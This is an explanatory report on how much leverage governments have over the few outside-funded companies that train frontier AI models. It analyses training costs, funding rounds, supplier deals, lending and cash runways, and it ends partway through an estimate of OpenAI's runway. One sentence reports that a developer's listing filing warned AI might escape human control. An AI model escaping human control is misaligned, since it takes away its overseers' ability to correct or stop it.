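# Government leverage over the few investor-funded companies that train frontier AI models

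## Why might a government find frontier AI easy to restrain?

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. Only a few companies train such models themselves, and several of them have relied on outside investors to pay for the work. Since 2022 some people who worry about the dangers of advanced AI have inferred that a government could hold the technology back with unusual ease. The argument runs like this:

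1. Training a frontier model costs so much that very few organisations can do it.
2. Those few need money from outside investors or lenders to keep paying for it.
3. They are registered companies, with known managers, offices and assets.
4. Investors avoid ventures that a state may stop.
5. A government with the motivation could therefore slow frontier development, or halt it.

The claims about cost, dependence on investors and investors' behaviour are factual, and they can be true one year and false the next. Because the developers are registered companies, officials know where to send an order, but that helps a government only if some law lets officials give those companies orders. The argument also depends heavily on political will, which is covered by the word "motivation".

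Two arguments share the premise about cost. The first is that the state can give orders to a company it can find, however the company is funded. The second is that the state can scare off investors, and may then never need to give the company orders. A developer that funds itself from revenue is still subject to orders, but losing investors would do it little harm.

### What a training run costs

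A training run is the computation that produces or improves a model. Thousands of specialised chips in a data centre work through a huge body of text and other data, and adjust the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) a little at a time until its predictions improve. People in the field call this computing work "compute" and count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of them a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter for every token, a token being a word or a fragment of one. For an imaginary model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of data, that gives

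6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

A training run of about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations would take about 9,500 years on one chip that sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. It would take about ten weeks on fifty thousand such chips, which is why a developer has to buy or rent so many.

Korinek and Vipra (2024) describe pre-training as the expensive first step, after which a company can adapt the same model to a wide range of uses. They thought a trillion-dollar model by the end of the decade "not inconceivable" if the trend in spending continued. Such high upfront costs favour a few large firms. Brookings' *Market concentration implications of foundation models* explains that a company's average cost per unit falls as its output grows, and that scarce talent, data and computing power keep newcomers out. It finds that the market tends towards natural monopoly, in which one firm can supply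 the whole market more cheaply than several.

The premise about cost holds only at the frontier, though, and the frontier moves. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that better algorithms and cheaper compute together make any given capability about ten times cheaper within roughly a year. At that rate, a capability that costs $1 billion today would cost $10 million in two years, and more organisations could afford it. A government would therefore have to deal with only a handful of companies to restrain the newest models, but with a growing number of organisations to keep a particular capability out of the world permanently.

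Many people can have frontier AI in their hands even if only a few companies develop it. A forum post, *Distinguishing ways AI can be “concentrated”*, separates the concentration of development, of the services that run the models, and of control over what the models do. The post described development as concentrating in a few firms and services as consolidating, while control stayed spread among many users. The argument for easy restraint concerns development, so it gives much less reason to expect that a government could recall models already in use.

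### How investors' money reaches a developer

A private company raises outside capital (money from investors or lenders rather than its own revenue) largely by creating new shares, or units of ownership, and selling them in funding rounds. In each round, the company negotiates a sale to a group of investors. The price of the latest shares, applied to the whole company, gives its valuation. Investors who pay $10 billion for 5% of a company value it at $200 billion, although nobody has offered to buy all of it for that. If the two sides want to make a deal before they agree on a price, the investors may instead provide a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares at a later round, usually at a discount.

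Venture capital investors buy shares in a private company in the hope of selling them later. For the largest companies, that sale often happens through a stock-market listing, which can also raise new capital. Before listing in the United States, a company must file a disclosure document, usually the S-1, with the securities regulator. Officials can learn of funding rounds and listings and sometimes intervene in them, but between these events a developer spends money it already has.

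The threat of a state shutdown would put investors off only if they believed it. Suppose an investor expects, averaged over good and bad outcomes, to get back three times the stake. If the investor also sees a probability q that the state will shut the company down and wipe out the stake, the expected return falls to 3(1 − q) times the stake, which is still more than the stake as long as q is below two-thirds. Real investors have other uses for their money and would leave at a lower q, but a vague prospect of regulation would hardly move them.

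Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, doubt that investors restrain anyone at present. They write that capital can price risk but "more often prices the speed". Developers have made enormous commitments for compute, which the paper says rest on a bet on fast progress, so the people who made the bet have a reason to resist a slowdown. That is a serious problem for the premise about investors. They may well flee a shutdown they think likely, but they may spend money to prevent one if they think they can.

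### Where the argument came from

Katja Grace, who writes for the research group AI Impacts, set out much of the case in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (22 December 2022). She complained that people who feared extinction from AI had dismissed the option of slowing it down. Her list of ways to do so included persuading funders and hardware makers to stop advancing the technology, moving investment into other research, and cutting the supply of compute by regulating production and trade. She argued that economic forces are weaker than people commonly think, though she did not claim that any of these measures would be easy. As examples, she pointed to valuable technologies that societies have held back out of caution, including nuclear energy, human cloning and a strep A vaccine, for which US regulators barred human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s.

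A forum post of the same period, *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, argued that a disaster could create the political will to restrain AI. It drew on the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear power station. By the author's account, activists then won rules so costly that new plants stopped making economic sense. The author expected a "near shutdown of AI research and maybe much of venture capital" if the media could pin millions of deaths on an AI laboratory. One reader replied that regulation will be "surprisingly effective" if only very large corporations can afford the specialised hardware, but will achieve as little as bans on strong encryption if anyone can build dangerous AI on an old laptop. The whole argument probably depends on which of these conditions holds.

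Other forum writers of the time added that so few firms would be easy to inspect and would have a lot to lose by breaking the law. Their critics asked for a version of the ban detailed enough to be a law. Readers of the post about disasters also doubted the political will. One suggested that the cause of a disaster might stay in dispute until the public had lost interest. Another observed that the nuclear rules had restricted power stations and left military uses almost untouched, a bad precedent for a technology that armed forces want.

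Rivalry between states further weakens a government's will to restrain AI, though perhaps less than people assume. Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI developer Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, gives an example with invented numbers. Suppose the risk of human extinction is 50% if a country builds superintelligent AI first and 60% if its rival does. A government that expects its rival to rush then has a strong reason to rush too. But if the risk is 10% when neither rushes, rushing alone adds 40 percentage points, so a government that expects restraint abroad has good reason to show restraint itself. A government's motivation to restrain AI, which the argument takes for granted, therefore depends partly on what it expects other governments to do.

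Some of the will to restrain frontier AI may come from inside the industry. In July 2026 Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies had signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. Developers may resist restraint less if their own leaders want a way to slow down. However, the signatories presumably do not think the government has these tools ready, since they asked for help building them.

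### Orders, money and chips

The most direct way to restrain frontier AI is to give the company an order. Ball argues that because a small number of firms build frontier systems, their work is "relatively legible to the law" without a massive increase in the state's capacity. He would apply the rules to the company as a whole. Developers update their models almost weekly, so a legal definition of a dangerous model goes out of date quickly, while the company remains identifiable. The most extreme form of this approach is nationalisation. In the discussion under *Distinguishing ways AI can be “concentrated”*, its author remarks that governments could always pass a law to nationalise the companies. That remark leaves out the obstacles that the legislature, the courts and the price could present. Ball thinks absolute control over all AI development is out of reach, because AI systems are easy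 to copy, improve fast and remain poorly understood even by researchers. He would have governance aim for "a modicum of order" instead.

A government can also restrain a developer through its funding. It can forbid an investment, attach conditions to it, or give investors reason to doubt that they will ever see a return. None of these measures requires an order to the developer, so they are useful where officials lack the power to give one. They work slowly, because a company with cash in the bank can keep training models after its investors leave.

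Research on controlling the inputs to AI, known as compute governance, starts from the fact that chips are easier to track and restrict than data and algorithms, which people can easily copy. Officials can count chips, and anyone who knows how many a developer has, how fast they are and how long they ran can use the calculation above to find the most compute a training run could have used. Sellers can also refuse to supply a customer, and a state can order them to refuse. Few firms make these chips. Nvidia designs most of the AI chips on sale, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced ones, and TSMC buys its most advanced lithography machines only from the Dutch company ASML. Carlsmith regards this "very specific supply chain" as a significant source of leverage for anyone who wants to restrain AI.

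A government has the most leverage over chips that have not yet been delivered. If it cuts off new supply, a developer still has the data centres it already runs, and a developer that designs its own chips depends on fewer outside suppliers. Large clusters of chips are also used for work unrelated to AI. A reader of the post about disasters asked how a state could ban them without wiping out much of that work, and how it would recognise AI work disguised as something else. Counting operations has another weakness. Ball points out that legislators set thresholds before developers began adding large amounts of reinforcement learning after pre-training, and that many of those thresholds would have missed the resulting models, although they were plainly at the frontier.

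### Four aims that need different amounts of power

A government can restrain AI developers in several ways, and it might find one easy and another impossible. The least demanding is to obtain information about what a developer is training, how much compute it is using, and what its tests have shown. To do this, the government needs to require developers to report and have some way to catch false reports. The small number of developers helps a great deal, since a modest staff can read all their reports.

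Setting conditions takes more, because somebody has to write a standard, judge whether a company meets it and impose a penalty if it does not. Carlsmith would make it illegal to proceed with a dangerous system until a neutral third party had certified that it met clear safety standards, with safety cases at least as detailed as those in nuclear power and commercial flight. He adds that this is vastly more than AI companies have to do now. A state that lacks the power to command companies can still offer them something they want. Under Ball's proposal, developers who opted in to oversight by government-authorised private bodies would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models.

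To delay development, a government has to hold back all the developers within its reach at once, or the cautious ones lose ground to the rest. Pressure on funding suits this aim better than the others, and Grace counts a general decline in funding as one form of slowing down. She also warns against dismissing a rule because it would not obstruct every dangerous project, and Carlsmith likewise thinks that limited or temporary success could make a significant difference.

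Stopping AI development takes far more power than any of these measures. A government would have to prevent current developers from resuming and new ones from starting, at home, abroad and in secret, while the cost of reaching any given capability falls, and no single government has that reach. *AI pause will likely backfire*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, opposes a global pause both because the world is unlikely ever to establish one that works and because the machinery needed to enforce it would raise the risk of permanent global tyranny to an unacceptable level. Carlsmith shares some of the worry about tyranny, since international restraint tends to concentrate power in whoever enforces it. He is more hopeful about domestic regulation, because a national government already exists to set and enforce the rules, but he still calls himself "fairly pessimistic" about it in absolute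 terms.

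## Who trains frontier models, and who pays for it?

In late 2026, five American companies train models at or near the frontier: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, which now belongs to Elon Musk's space company SpaceX. China has about a dozen serious developers, and a few of them are close behind. Europe has Mistral, a French company that is further behind. Most of these companies do not depend on venture capital now, and some may never have.

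### Who is at the frontier

Any such list depends on how capability is measured. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, combines nine tests into one index that gives equal weight to office work, coding, science and general ability. Tests with private questions or answers make up 60% of the index, so developers can't easily train a model on the answers. On 27 October Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 57. The two companies held the top five places, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 50. The lead can change within weeks. In November Claude Fable 5.2 reached 65 and overtook a newer Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

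The research group Epoch AI keeps its own index, and the same three companies lead it. In October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart 2026) ranked Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra joint first, with Gemini 4 Argon close behind at 166. Gaps of a point or two on this index mean little. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, scored 166 in *The Epoch Brief* but 164 in Lee's earlier *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

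Users rank the developers differently. On Arena, a website where people vote on answers without knowing which model wrote them, Google held the top three places in the week of 16 to 22 November, Meta's Muse Wonder came fourth, and Anthropic's models took the next six places (IT之家, *AI 大模型周榜*, 2026). OpenAI had no model in the top ten, although it was a point behind the leader on the Artificial Analysis index three weeks earlier. Arena measures which answers people prefer, which is a poor guide to how well a model does hard technical work, but it is the main evidence here for counting Meta among the leaders.

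xAI has a weaker claim. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) placed Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and of SpaceX, xAI's owner, in the AI "race", but no xAI model made Arena's top ten in November. Mistral is missing from the top places in all of these rankings.

There are more Chinese developers. HK01's *最新AI模型排名出爐 Gemini力壓GPT登頂 DeepSeek跌出三甲* (2026) lists the November results of SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmark that tested 19 models. Gemini 4 Argon came first with 73.62. The best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 61.46, followed by models from DeepSeek (58.95) and Z.ai, also known as Zhipu (50.66). Alibaba and Tencent came next, and ByteDance, MiniMax, StepFun, Xiaomi, iFlytek and Meituan were further down. The number of frontier developers would therefore range from four or five, all American, on a strict count to nearly twenty, most of them Chinese, on a generous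 one.

### Why there are so few

The imaginary training run described earlier used fifty thousand chips for ten weeks, or about 84 million chip-hours. If one chip rents for $2 to $4 an hour, the run costs between $170 million and $340 million. Real frontier runs may well cost more. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of the largest runs had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016 and would pass $1 billion by 2027 if the trend held. Their 90% confidence interval for the annual growth factor was 2.0 to 3.1. Over three years, the low end of that range would multiply costs by eight and the high end by about thirty.

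Developers rarely publish the cost of a training run, but Anthropic's accounts provide a ceiling. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. That sum covered every experiment and training run, as well as the computing needed to answer customers' requests. A single frontier run in 2026 probably costs between a few hundred million dollars and a few billion.

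Hundreds of companies could pay a bill of that size once, but far fewer could keep paying it as it grows. Anthropic's spending on compute, for example, nearly quadrupled in a year. A developer also has to pay for the experiments before a large run and for failed attempts, and then has to start on the next model within months.

Even a newcomer with enough money would have to compete for chips and data centres with established developers, which use the same suppliers and reserve capacity years ahead. Anthropic expects to pay for Google-designed chips that will arrive between 2028 and 2031. OpenAI rents computing from five cloud companies (firms that let customers use the machines in their data centres) and draws on five sources of chips, including its own design, which it is developing with Broadcom.

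Skilled staff are scarce as well. The Epoch AI researchers found that staff and chips were the two largest costs of developing models such as GPT-4. The industry's leading people come from a small circle. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Musk co-founded OpenAI before he started xAI. This history suggests that the number of frontier developers stays small while the companies change, so a government that watched only the current leaders could miss the next one. Anthropic reached first place about five years after its founding because well-known researchers could persuade investors to pay for the chips.

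### Where the money comes from

The developers pay for their work in different ways. OpenAI (2026) announced a round of $122 billion on 31 March, and Anthropic (2026) announced one of $65 billion on 28 May. The Tech Portal reported the proceeds of Anthropic's stock-market listing in November and of SpaceX's in June. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) gives the figures for OpenAI's later fundraising, xAI's last private round and the round that DeepSeek was negotiating in October. Axios and Hindustan Times reported the sums that Google and Meta planned to raise.

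| Developer | Position in late November 2026 | Main sources of money |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (US) | Private | $122 billion promised in March 2026; another $11 billion by 6 November |
| Anthropic (US) | Listed since 19 November 2026 | $65 billion in May 2026; $107.3 billion in share sales at the listing |
| xAI (US) | Part of SpaceX, which listed in June 2026 | A private round of $20 billion; $85.7 billion from SpaceX's listing |
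| Google (US) | Self-funded, listed | Profits and bonds; a plan in June 2026 to raise $80 billion |
| Meta (US) | Self-funded, listed | Profits and bonds; an attempt in October 2026 to raise up to $95 billion |
| Mistral (France) | Private | €1.7 billion in September 2025, with ASML as lead investor |
| Moonshot AI (China) | Private | Private investors, including Alibaba |
| DeepSeek (China) | Private | The hedge fund High-Flyer; reportedly near a $12 billion round in October 2026 |
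| Z.ai and MiniMax (China) | Listed in Hong Kong since January 2026 | Private rounds, then share sales |
| Alibaba, Tencent, Xiaomi and Baidu (China) | Self-funded, listed | Profits from their other businesses |
| ByteDance (China) | Self-funded, private | Profits from its other businesses, including its video apps |

Self-funded companies also use outside money. Google and Meta raise large sums to build data centres faster than their profits alone would allow, but their lenders can count on being repaid from advertising income even if the AI work earns nothing, so fear of a state shutdown of AI would do little to cut off their credit. The sums look smaller in China. The $12 billion that DeepSeek hoped to raise is about a tenth of OpenAI's March round, which suggests that a developer can stay fairly close behind the leaders for much less money.

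### What the largest rounds consisted of

OpenAI described the $122 billion as "committed capital", meaning that investors had promised it but had not necessarily paid it. Amazon promised $50 billion, and Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank promised $30 billion each, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). Together they promised $110 billion, or 90% of the round. Amazon will pay $35 billion of its share only if OpenAI goes public or reaches a technological milestone. The remaining $12 billion came from about two dozen other institutions, including venture capital firms such as Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz, and from individual investors, who put in more than $3 billion through their banks.

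OpenAI had more trouble raising its next round. The Straits Times' *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding at US$1.4 trillion value* (2026) reports that at the end of September the company was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. By early November OpenAI had cut the target to between $15 billion and $20 billion, which Nairametrics attributes to growing doubts about whether heavy spending on AI infrastructure can last. So investors can become less willing to invest without any government pressure. But those who provided the first $11 billion still accepted a valuation of $1.25 trillion, 47% higher than in March.

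OpenAI has put off its stock market listing until 2027. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, linked the delay to concerns about AI safety, according to an Associated Press overview that Boston 25 News carried. The delay leaves OpenAI more dependent on private investors than any of its American rivals.

Anthropic relied more on investment firms. Altimeter Capital, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia led its $65 billion round in May, which valued the company at $965 billion. But large cloud companies had already promised $15 billion of the $65 billion (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion since its founding by the time it filed for its listing, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*.

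The listing then raised another three-quarters of that amount. Buyers took 980 million shares at $83 each, or $81.3 billion. Anthropic sold about 956 million of the shares and existing shareholders sold the rest, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026). Anthropic raised roughly $79 billion from its part before fees, and seven technology companies agreed to buy another $26 billion of shares directly from it. Investors reportedly asked for nearly seven times as many shares as were on offer, even though Anthropic's filing described its dispute with the US government and warned that AI might escape human control. The valuation was about $1.5 trillion, counting every share that Anthropic may have to issue. This was lower than some had hoped, as people had discussed $2 trillion in October.

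PitchBook, which collects data on private investment, found that OpenAI and Anthropic received over 60% of all venture capital committed to American start-ups in the first half of 2026. Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* presents this as a danger for venture funds, which have staked their investors' returns on a handful of companies. The two developers announced rounds worth $217 billion in those six months, including $30 billion that Anthropic raised in February. At least $95 billion came from Amazon, Nvidia and the cloud companies behind Anthropic, and another $30 billion came from SoftBank. More than half of the money therefore came from large corporations, most of which had something to sell to the company they were funding. PitchBook's finding does not prove that the two developers depend on venture funds.

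### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Supplier investment is outside capital from a chip or cloud company that also sells to the developer. Suppose a cloud company buys $10 billion of new shares in a developer, and the developer signs a contract to rent $30 billion of computing from it over several years. The developer pays the rent as it trains and runs its models, so the original $10 billion returns to the cloud company as revenue. The cloud company can spend that revenue on more chips and data centres, and it still owns the shares. The developer must find the other $20 billion from customers or other investors.

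Anthropic made a deal of this kind in November 2025. Microsoft promised to invest up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, according to AllMind AI's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Nvidia also benefits from Anthropic's spending on Azure, because Microsoft buys many of its chips from Nvidia.

Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and may add up to $15 billion, while Anthropic has promised to spend $110 billion with Amazon by 2036. Google has invested about $23 billion and committed $20 billion more, and Anthropic must spend $114.5 billion with Google by 2033. Google can tie some of its funding to revenue targets. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) puts that amount at $30 billion, while Hindustan Times gives $20 billion.

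Critics call these arrangements "circular deals" because the money suppliers invest in a developer comes back to them as spending. But even if Amazon and Google invest everything they have offered, Amazon's investment will cover only 30% of what Anthropic has promised to spend with it, and Google's only 38%. Anthropic has to earn or raise the rest. The suppliers also help it earn revenue. In the first half of 2026, 48% of Anthropic's revenue came from customers who bought Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which bill the customer, keep a fee and pass on the remainder.

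The share sale that accompanied Anthropic's listing brought in more suppliers. Google and Nvidia each agreed to pay $10 billion, AMD $2.5 billion, Broadcom, Micron and Microsoft $1 billion each, and TSMC $500 million, according to Financial Express' *Who are Anthropic’s anchor investors?*. They receive non-voting shares, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of those shares as "primarily strategic business partners". Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* reports that Amazon would own 14.7% of the company and Google 13.7% after the listing.

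Some investors in these companies are also their suppliers, so they have reasons to keep investing even if a government might stop the work. If Amazon withdrew, for example, it would lose one of its largest customers and endanger a stake worth more than $100 billion. However, the small number of suppliers also means that officials have few companies to approach. Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC have each paid or promised money to both OpenAI and Anthropic, and both developers need what these companies sell. A government that could direct those four suppliers would have leverage over both developers' funding and chip supply.

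### Foreign states and lenders

Some of the investors belong to governments. Several sovereign wealth funds, which are state-owned investment funds, have bought into frontier developers. Singapore's GIC led Anthropic's February round with the investment firm Coatue and co-led its May round. MGX of Abu Dhabi co-led OpenAI's March round, which Singapore's Temasek also joined. A group of investors from the United Arab Emirates joined OpenAI's autumn round. Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company Humain put $3 billion into xAI in February and expected its stake to turn into SpaceX shares.

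These sums are small compared with the suppliers' money. OpenAI did not announce how much each fund paid, but MGX and Temasek are very unlikely to have invested more than $9 billion together, because that is all that remains of the March round after subtracting what the three largest investors and the individuals put in. Sovereign funds matter more for what they might do later. If the US government scared American investors away, a foreign state that wanted access to the technology might willingly replace them, if American law allowed it.

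Lenders often finance the chips instead of the developer. In Anthropic's arrangement, a company set up for the purpose borrows money to buy chips and rents them to Anthropic. The chip company Broadcom guarantees the debt. The first of these deals raised $35 billion, and Broadcom announced another worth $63 billion the day Anthropic filed for its listing. That same week, SpaceX signed a lease for equipment worth about $40 billion.

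Anthropic also borrows directly. It owed Amazon $6.2 billion in convertible notes at the end of June, and it can draw up to $77 billion more from Amazon, Broadcom and Google. Rijo found that Broadcom's $42 billion in notes help pay for the chips Anthropic rents, and that they carry 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt instead of paying in cash. If the interest compounds yearly, $42 billion grows to about $65 billion in five years. Banks have offered Anthropic a $15 billion credit line, and OpenAI had one of about $4.7 billion that it had not drawn on at the end of March.

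Lenders are easier to scare than shareholders. An investor who hopes to triple a stake can accept a high chance of a shutdown, as the earlier calculation showed. A lender who earns 9% in a year, and would lose everything in a shutdown, breaks even when

1.09 × (1 − q) = 1,

so a chance q of about 8% is enough to wipe out the expected profit. Real lenders would recover part of their money from the chips, or from Broadcom, and would put up with more risk than that. Still, a credible threat from a government would probably reach the price of a developer's loans well before it emptied a share sale.

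### Is the field still venture-funded?

Of the five American developers, only OpenAI is still a private company that depends on selling shares to private investors, and three corporations promised nine-tenths of the money in its largest funding round. Anthropic did too until November 2026, although Amazon and Google alone had supplied some $41 billion of its funding. xAI raised private capital until SpaceX absorbed it. Google and Meta never needed venture capital for their AI work. The term "investor-funded" fits Mistral and Moonshot better, and DeepSeek is moving towards outside investment after years of funding from a hedge fund, but these three companies are further from the frontier.

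OpenAI and Anthropic are more accurately described as outside-funded than investor-funded. Both still needed enormous sums from others in 2026, as the argument for easy restraint assumes, but much of the money now comes from suppliers, lenders and the stock market. Shareholders who lose confidence in a listed company can sell their shares to someone else, but the company keeps the money it raised. After SpaceX listed, its shares fell to 15% below their offering price, according to Axios. That would make a further share sale more expensive, but SpaceX kept the $85.7 billion it had raised and was still able to sign its equipment lease in October.

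*Who Could Fund Future Artificial Intelligence Development?* (Parker, Miller and Levaunt, RAND, 2025) sets out a range of scenarios for who might fund training if models keep consuming exponentially more electricity and chips. It reports that some people want governments to coordinate national and global resources behind huge investments, while others think the private sector may well find the money by itself. So far the private sector has found it. OpenAI and Anthropic together raised or secured promises of about $330 billion between February and November 2026.

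It is uncertain how much more private money can cover, since Anthropic alone has committed to almost $900 billion of purchases and leases. Customers may cover a growing part of the cost, as Anthropic's revenue reached almost $17 billion in the third quarter. If they do not, developers will have to return to the stock and bond markets or turn to governments. A state that paid for training could write conditions into the contract and stop paying if the developer broke them, without having to frighten private investors. It would also have its own reason to let the training continue, because public money would be at stake.

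## How long could a developer keep training if investors stopped paying?

A developer that lost its investors could go on training models until its cash ran out. The time this takes is its runway, meaning how long a company can meet its costs from cash and revenue without new outside capital:

runway = cash ÷ (yearly outflow − yearly inflow)

A company with $20 billion in cash that spends $15 billion a year and takes in $5 billion a year can operate for two years without new investment. If it takes in as much as it spends, it can do without investors for as long as that stays true.

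Anthropic raised no new capital in the third quarter of 2026, and its cash and short-term investments stayed about the same. It had $131.7 billion at the end of June, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026), and $131.8 billion at the end of September, according to The Tech Portal. Payments from customers and interest on its savings therefore seem to have covered three months of bills, although a cash balance also depends on when bills fall due. The blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* puts cash flow for the first half of the year at about $3.9 billion. Cash flow had been negative from 2023 to 2025.

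Anthropic's reported net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026 looks inconsistent with these figures because $94.3 billion of it came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). The notes convert into shares, so they gain value when Anthropic's valuation rises. Accounting rules count that increase as a loss, even though no cash leaves the company. If a government threat lowered the valuation, Anthropic would record a gain on any notes still outstanding.

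The operating loss, which leaves such items out, was only $1.26 billion over the nine months. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. According to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), the amended filing attributes the third-quarter loss to $5.0 billion of computing rented at short notice, which costs much more than computing under long contracts, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without the donation charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion that quarter. No auditor has checked these quarterly accounts.

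### Three cases for Anthropic

Anthropic's future bills are much larger than its past ones. By 2 November it had signed purchase commitments and leases worth $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Eight days later the total was $900.9 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). About $70 billion is due in the year to September 2027. The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* reports that $447.5 billion is due before the end of 2030. That leaves an average of about $116 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. Most of the rest is due between 2031 and 2045.

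The company also has to pay staff, sales partners and other costs. Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* (2026) gives operating expenses of $17.5 billion for the third quarter. Subtracting $9.9 billion for compute and the $2.0 billion for donations leaves $5.6 billion, or about $22 billion a year. This slightly overstates the cash needed, because some employees' pay comes in shares. Adding these costs brings outflow to about $92 billion in the first year and $138 billion a year after that.

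Anthropic had $131.8 billion on 30 September 2026, and its part of the November share sales added about $105 billion. The table therefore starts with $237 billion and counts from 30 September. It assumes that Anthropic honours every commitment, signs no new ones and keeps its other costs constant.

| Case | Yearly revenue | Shortfall in first year | Runway at first-year rate | Runway as commitments rise |
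|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new capital, revenue as in the third quarter | $68 billion | $24 billion | 9.9 years | 4.0 years |
| No new capital, revenue halved | $34 billion | $58 billion | 4.1 years | 2.7 years |
| No new capital, no revenue | None | $92 billion | 2.6 years | 2.1 years |

The last column is the better guide. Even with no revenue, Anthropic could pay its bills until about autumn 2028. It released new models in both September and November 2026, so a government that relied only on investors' fear would see many more releases before the company ran out of money.

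The government would have had a shorter wait if it had acted before the listing. Without the money from the listing, the developer's funds would have lasted about two and a half years with revenue at its present level, and one year and three months with no revenue.

Some of the assumptions may be too generous. Anthropic expects to rent more computing at short notice, beyond its listed commitments. Spending another $20 billion a year on this would shorten the first case by about a year and the last by about three months. However, the table also leaves out up to $92 billion in loans that Amazon, Broadcom, Google and the banks have already offered. A lender might find a reason to withhold them if a shutdown looked likely.

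Revenue is the largest uncertainty. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that customers who pay by use provided 79% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that five customers provided about a quarter. Many can leave at any time, so revenue could conceivably halve suddenly. But it also rose by 47% between the second and third quarters. Digitec calculates that another year of growth at that rate would bring in about $200 billion, more than enough to pay every bill in the table. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises the possibility that demand for Anthropic's products is nearing saturation, in which case the company could struggle to meet its commitments.

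### Could Anthropic stop paying for chips?

Anthropic could make its money last longer by ending some contracts, but it can't freely end most of the large ones. It must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum sums whether or not it uses the machines, and it can leave only if the supplier breaks the contract or, in Microsoft's case, fails to deliver. The main exception is a deal to rent Nvidia chips from SpaceX's AI business, which at full delivery costs about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year. From early 2027 either side can end it on 90 days' notice, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Ending the deal would save Anthropic a lot of money, but it would lose the chips. SpaceX, which is a rival, could also end the deal.

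IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cites a Reuters estimate that about 80% of Anthropic's earlier total of $518 billion in commitments was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. If the money ran out, suppliers with large stakes in Anthropic might well prefer to renegotiate.

A developer with plenty of cash can still run short of chips. According to The Standard, Anthropic warns in its amended filing that it may not get all the computing it has contracted for if its partners cannot raise the money to buy chips. Those partners depend on lenders, who are more easily scared off than shareholders. Pressure on the lenders could therefore reduce a developer's computing supply years before the developer runs out of cash.

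Managers would also react before the money ran out. Anthropic buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so if it expected no more outside money, it would presumably start by signing fewer new contracts. Its training runs might stop growing about a year later, even with more than $100 billion left in the bank.

### OpenAI's runway is harder to work out

OpenAI doesn't publish accounts. It has filed confidentially for a listing, so the securities regulator can see a draft of its finances. The public doesn't know how much cash OpenAI holds, how much of its March funding has arrived, when its computing bills are due, or how it divides its computing between training models and serving customers.

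Forecasts of its cash burn, meaning cash spent minus cash received, differ widely. DonanımHaber's *Anthropic, 2028'de 70 milyar dolar gelir hedefliyor* (2025) gave $14 billion for 2026 and a total of $115 billion through 2029. If that total starts in 2026, the burn would average about $34 billion a year from 2027 through 2029. Some reports put the burn much higher, at about $280 billion by 2030, or $56 billion a year if spread evenly over five years.

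Without the $35 billion that Amazon made conditional, the promises OpenAI received between March and early November come to $98 billion. OpenAI has spent some of it since March, and it also had money from earlier rounds, so the true balance could lie on either side. With $98 billion and no new capital, its runway would be

98 ÷ 56 = 1.75 years

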